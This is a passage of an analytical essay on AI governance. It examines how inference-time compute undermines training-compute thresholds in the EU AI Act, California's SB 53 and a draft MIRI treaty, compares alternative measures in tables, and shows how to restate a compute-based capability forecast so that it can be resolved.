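Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like a 10^27 FLOP model when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. His rule of thumb, however, equates one order of magnitude of inference compute with 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so the model would gain 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. At 0.5, the bottom of the range he took from earlier studies, it would perform like a 10^26 FLOP model. Even this lower estimate reaches California's threshold, although the model's training compute is only a tenth of the EU's threshold.

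Ord later softened the conclusion. In the abstract of the February paper, he wrote that rapid growth of inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm" of governance by training thresholds. In his October report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" measures based on training thresholds, but that regulators need not abandon the thresholds. He expects the most capable systems to remain above the threshold because models trained with a great deal of compute also benefit from longer inference.

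Ord treats inference at deployment separately from inference during training. His first concern about deployment is that someone could spend 100,000 times the usual amount on a few important tasks. A person seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance only a few times, so the cost per task is much less of an obstacle than for a company with millions of customers.

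During training, a developer can have a model reason at length and then train the next model on the results. This compute counts toward the EU threshold, so Ord's concern in this case is secrecy. He reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only when a company puts a model on the EU market, which would let the company go through many rounds of improvement unobserved. Ansari cites an analysis in which Pistillo concludes that the Act also covers systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. If Pistillo is right, the remaining problem is how to enforce the Act's duties for those systems.

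Ruiloba Portilla answered both arguments in August 2026. He concluded that training thresholds remain usable because the gains from inference plateau, but still advised regulators to allow for a jump in capability from inference when setting them. He considered inference during training the more serious challenge.

The leveling off may partly reflect how people test models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Their software summarized earlier work when a conversation grew too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. Scores rose well beyond the usual budgets on cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. The researchers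 warn that a plateau elsewhere can come from the tester's limit on time or turns.

This weakens Ruiloba Portilla's case but doesn't refute it. In some of the tests, the software told the model whether each answer was right. Few users could give a model that feedback, although a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. The models were also frontier systems, so the results don't show that a 10^24 FLOP model could match them. Ruiloba Portilla is probably right that training limits what inference can add, but nobody has found that limit for a model just below a legal threshold.

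### What a usable measure needs

Ideally, a regulator would use a measure that is known before a model's release, stays fixed afterwards and predicts capability. None of the proposals meets all three conditions.

| Measure | Known before release? | Can it change after release? | Does it predict capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, with a margin for inference | yes | only through more training | roughly |
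| Post-training compute | yes | yes, if anyone trains the model further | poorly, because small RL runs can bring large gains |
| Weighted sum of training and inference | only the training part | yes, with every user's budget | on some tasks, within limits |
| Developer's spending or revenue | yes | yes, regardless of the model | only indirectly |
| Measured capability | yes, but only once there is a model to test | yes, with new tools or larger budgets | best, if the test allows enough inference |
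| Declared inference budget | yes, for the developer's own service | yes, when the settings change | not by itself |

### Lowering the training threshold

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold by as much as inference might add. Suppose a government wants to cover every model that could perform like a 10^26 FLOP model does with ordinary inference. The new threshold depends on how much extra inference the government allows for, and on how much pretraining each order of magnitude of inference is worth:

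| Extra inference | Worth 0.5 OOM | Worth 0.7 OOM | Worth 1 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 10,000 times | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

The answers differ by a factor of 1,000. DeepSeek-R1, at about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall just below the middle figure in the first row. At the lowest figure, the law would cover training runs that cost about $20,000 at Epoch AI's price, and most of those runs would be harmless.

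*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommend instead raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. A higher threshold makes sense if the law is meant to track the most advanced models, and a lower one if it is meant to cover any model above a fixed level of danger.

Ord suggests a combined threshold. The law would cover models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, as well as those above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference. This would cover R1 and probably GPT-5. But most leading models are now reasoning models, so the lower figure would almost always determine which models are covered. Another company could also add reasoning training to an open model after its release, bringing it under the law. Ord concedes that his scheme is more complex and blurs the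 clear boundary that makes thresholds attractive.

### A separate limit on post-training

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes much stricter limits in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 and ban post-training above 10^23. People could keep using existing models of any size, but any further training of them would count as post-training.

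The draft is unusually precise about how to count training compute. A training run is any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including RL and self-play. A developer counts the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, then 10^24 of them count as 2 × 10^24, while 10^24 8-bit operations still count as 10^24. The total therefore can't fall below the number of operations performed. However, the definitions don't mention synthetic data or specify whether successive post-training runs on one model are added together.

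Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL training used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the post-training limit. The lower estimate for R1-Zero, 3.75% of pretraining compute, is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the limit. Microsoft's RL for Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP, too little to require monitoring. The limit would therefore stop RL on the scale of R1 but not every method of adding reasoning, particularly if a developer can start from a larger model's written solutions.

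MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI prefers thresholds based on FLOP to ones based on capability because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it. MIRI acknowledges that the effects of post-training and inference are uncertain, and describes its threshold of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. It set the threshold below the training compute of several current models to leave room for error.

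The proposal also restricts research on algorithms to keep the relation between compute and capability stable. Without those restrictions, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would let a 10^24 FLOP run two years from now match a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run today. The treaty's technical director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Combining a FLOP threshold with limits on algorithm research is more coherent than fixing the threshold by law while algorithms improve, but it requires far more intrusive rules.

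Enforcement is harder for post-training than for large training runs. The draft lets owners run clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring, and MIRI calculates that such a cluster, running at full speed, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At a more typical 40% of full speed, it would need five years, but it would reach the post-training limit in six months and the monitoring threshold in 18 days. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

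The draft does not limit inference. It states that once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, by more invasive means. Its limits therefore work only if countries adopt them before such a model exists.

Other treaty proposals set very different thresholds, which suggests that the numbers are based on little measurement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four specify thresholds, with training bans that start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and only MIRI's includes a numerical limit on post-training. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025), Bilge's proposal reserves models above 10^23 FLOP for an international laboratory and sets a further threshold at 2.5 × 10^25.

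### A weighted sum of training and inference

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose putting both kinds of compute into one index:

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and *a* and *b* are weights. They call the formula imperfect and specify neither the weights nor whether C_inf covers one task, one user or a model's whole lifetime.

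Ord's rule provides weights of 1 and 0.7. With logarithms to base 10 and inference measured per task, the index for two models is:

| Inference per task | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 24 + 10.5 = 34.5 | 25 + 10.5 = 35.5 |
| 10^17 FLOP | 24 + 11.9 = 35.9 | 25 + 11.9 = 36.9 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 24 + 13.3 = 37.3 | 25 + 13.3 = 38.3 |

The smaller model needs 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times as much inference to match the larger one. If a law set its threshold at 36, the smaller model would cross it at 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP per task and the larger one at 5.2 × 10^15. The ranking also depends on the weight given to inference. If the smaller model uses 30 times as much inference as the larger one, it ranks slightly higher at a weight of 0.7 but lower at 0.5.

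A more basic problem is that the user often chooses C_inf. One customer may ask the smaller model for a quick answer that takes 10^15 FLOP, and another may run it for hours and use 10^19. The index is 34.5 for the first customer and 37.3 for the second, even though the parameters are the same, so the developer can't report a single value before release. Ord says that including inference in the index would regulate dangerous uses rather than the dangerous objects that thresholds are meant to regulate.

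Regulators could try to remove the ambiguity by fixing the inference budget. If they used 10^17 FLOP for every model, the second term would always be 11.9, and the index would rank models by training compute alone. They could instead use the largest budget anyone might choose, but there is no obvious maximum because users can always make more attempts. The formula would then keep raising the smaller model's score far beyond the point where extra inference stops helping. Finding that point for each model requires capability tests, which would make the index largely redundant.

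The weight on inference also varies between models and tasks. It is near zero for working out where a photograph was taken, where reasoning brought little improvement, and it was probably small for most models before reasoning training. The index may be useful for rough comparisons among reasoning models on one kind of task, a much narrower use than deciding which models a law covers.

A government could limit training compute and inference compute separately instead of combining them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and another of 10^20 FLOP per second on the computers running a model. If a larger model is used to teach a smaller one, the smaller model's training total includes the larger model's training compute, which the EU's count excludes. The inference cap is well defined because it applies to a cluster's speed, but it would hardly limit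 reasoning on a single task. If o3-preview had 100 billion active parameters, its larger run used about 10^19 FLOP per puzzle, which a cluster at the cap could complete in a tenth of a second.

### Regulating the developer

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing duties on the company instead of the model. Ord sees the secrecy of internal development as a reason to consider this approach. A company's duties could then cover models it uses only internally, and they wouldn't depend on where one training run ends and the next begins.

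Spending on research and development compute would be a better measure than revenue for this purpose. It includes the experiments, teacher models and synthetic data that a count of the final training run's compute may leave out. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025, regardless of the FLOP totals of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Both measures, like the revenue tests in the state laws, are poor guides to what a particular model can do. R1's final run would cost about $7 million at Epoch AI's price, so a company that kept its other costs low might match R1 while staying well below a threshold set for the largest developers. A company's new model and its old chatbot can also fall under the same duties, so regulators would still need a way to decide which of its models to examine closely.

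### Testing capability at a stated budget

Capability thresholds come closest to what the laws are trying to regulate. Ansari describes a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to classify models for the EU by their performance in four cognitive domains. Ord suggests testing for specific dangerous abilities, assuming a large inference budget. He notes that the EU could use such tests under its existing power to designate models, but California could not under SB 53.

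MIRI's objection about timing is serious for an agreement that tries to prevent dangerous models from existing, but less so for laws about release, because developers can test earlier versions during training and the finished model before they sell it. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as an initial filter and discusses capability evaluations as an alternative.

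The tests need generous token budgets to be informative. McFadyen and colleagues found that testing with a single small budget can increasingly understate capability as models improve. They allowed 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with a typical published limit of 64,000. They recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. Results at low cost show what many people could do, while results at high cost show what a well-funded group could do.

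Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, turns this into regulatory proposals. Under Caparelli Piochi's plan, developers would:

- declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call to the model
- test dangerous capabilities at that budget
- keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, for auditors to inspect on request

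Much of the necessary accounting already exists. Ansari finds that four major providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, record token use for every request, and that their systems count reasoning tokens. These records work best when the provider cooperates. Neither the records nor Caparelli Piochi's declared limits can control what someone does with an open model after downloading it. For open models, he proposes disclosure in the model's documentation instead.

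A limit per call is also a poor measure of an agent's total token use, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call but allowed up to 30 million tokens in total on some coding tasks. A declaration of 16,000 would have left out most of that budget. Developers would also need to declare the number of calls, but a customer could still start the task again from a second account.

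Caparelli Piochi warns that an agent system's total inference can far exceed the compute used to train its model. This is plausible across all users, but not for an ordinary task. An agent that makes 300 calls of 100,000 tokens each to a model with 91 billion parameters uses about 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP training run. Testing models with large inference budgets is useful because those budgets can change what a model can do, even when they add little to total compute.

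Recording the model's reasoning is the least certain of the three reforms. *The Inference Gap* acknowledges that a visible chain of thought does not reliably show how the model reached its answer. An auditor could therefore use the records to see what an agent did and how many tokens it used, but not to confirm why it acted. None of the reforms identifies which models to test, so they would work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

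### Restating a forecast

The same choices can turn a vague forecast into one that a platform can resolve. Suppose a forecaster writes that "a 10^27 FLOP model will do a month of a software engineer's work". A resolvable version would be:

*Before January 1, 2029, will a publicly released model trained with between 1 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP complete at least 80 of 100 specified software projects, each of which takes an experienced engineer about a month, using at most 100 million tokens per project?*

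The upper limit on training compute prevents a much larger model from confirming the forecast. The set of projects is hypothetical, and a real question would have to name one that already exists. It would also need the following rules:

| Part | Rule | Cost in simplicity | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Count pretraining, RL updates, every attempt generated during RL and all private synthetic data, including rejected samples. Exclude failed experiments, evaluations and the training of teacher models. | The total may require figures that only the developer has. | Totals are higher than in forecasts that counted only pretraining. |
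| Inference budget | Count input, output and hidden reasoning tokens across all calls and parallel attempts. | Testers have to meter every call. | Most older forecasts set no budget. |
| Capability test | Fix the projects when the question opens. Allow any public, general-purpose harness, one final submission and no feedback on correctness. Average five runs. | Testing is expensive, and the harness needs its own rules. | The result concerns one test, while older forecasts often concerned whole occupations. |
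| Sources | For compute, use a developer's total if it follows the counting rule, and otherwise Epoch AI's central estimate. For the score, use a named independent tester. | The answer depends on what these organizations publish. | Estimates may follow a different rule from older figures. |
| Fallback | If there is no compute figure six months after the deadline, use the median of estimates from three researchers named in advance. Annul the question if fewer than two can give one, or if nobody has tested a qualifying model. | Resolution takes longer and involves judgment. | Annulled questions drop out of the forecaster's record. |

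The question resolves No only if someone has tested a qualifying model and none has passed by the deadline, so a lack of evidence can't count as a failure. But secrecy can annul the question, especially since, as Ansari points out, even governments rely on companies' self-reported compute figures.

The original sentence may also have meant that a model *needs* 10^27 FLOP to do the work. That claim requires a companion question, with the same test and token budget, about models trained with less:

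| Event | "10^27 is enough" | "10^27 is necessary" |
|---|---|---|
| A 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP model passes with 60 million tokens | Yes | unaffected |
| The same model passes only with 500 million tokens, and no other qualifying model passes | No | unaffected |
| An 8 × 10^26 FLOP model passes within the budget | unaffected | refuted |
| A 5 × 10^27 FLOP model passes within the budget | unaffected | unaffected |

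The budget is in tokens because providers already report them. A budget in FLOP would be fairer to smaller models, whose tokens take less compute, but outsiders rarely know how many parameters a closed model uses. A budget in dollars would be easy to check but would buy more inference every year. The limit of 100 million tokens matches the maximum McFadyen and colleagues allowed for The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps.

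The inference budget is the biggest obstacle to comparisons with older forecasts. A forecaster in 2022 might have imagined a model answering in about 1,000 tokens, a hundred-thousandth of this budget. Ord's rule would convert the difference into 3.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, but nobody has shown that the rule holds over such a range. A better solution is to run the test at several budgets, say 1,000, 1 million and 100 million tokens, and to publish training compute separately for each stage. Readers could then compare the old forecast with the result whose budget is closest to what the forecaster had in mind, though a model with the smallest budget would almost certainly score zero on a month-long project.
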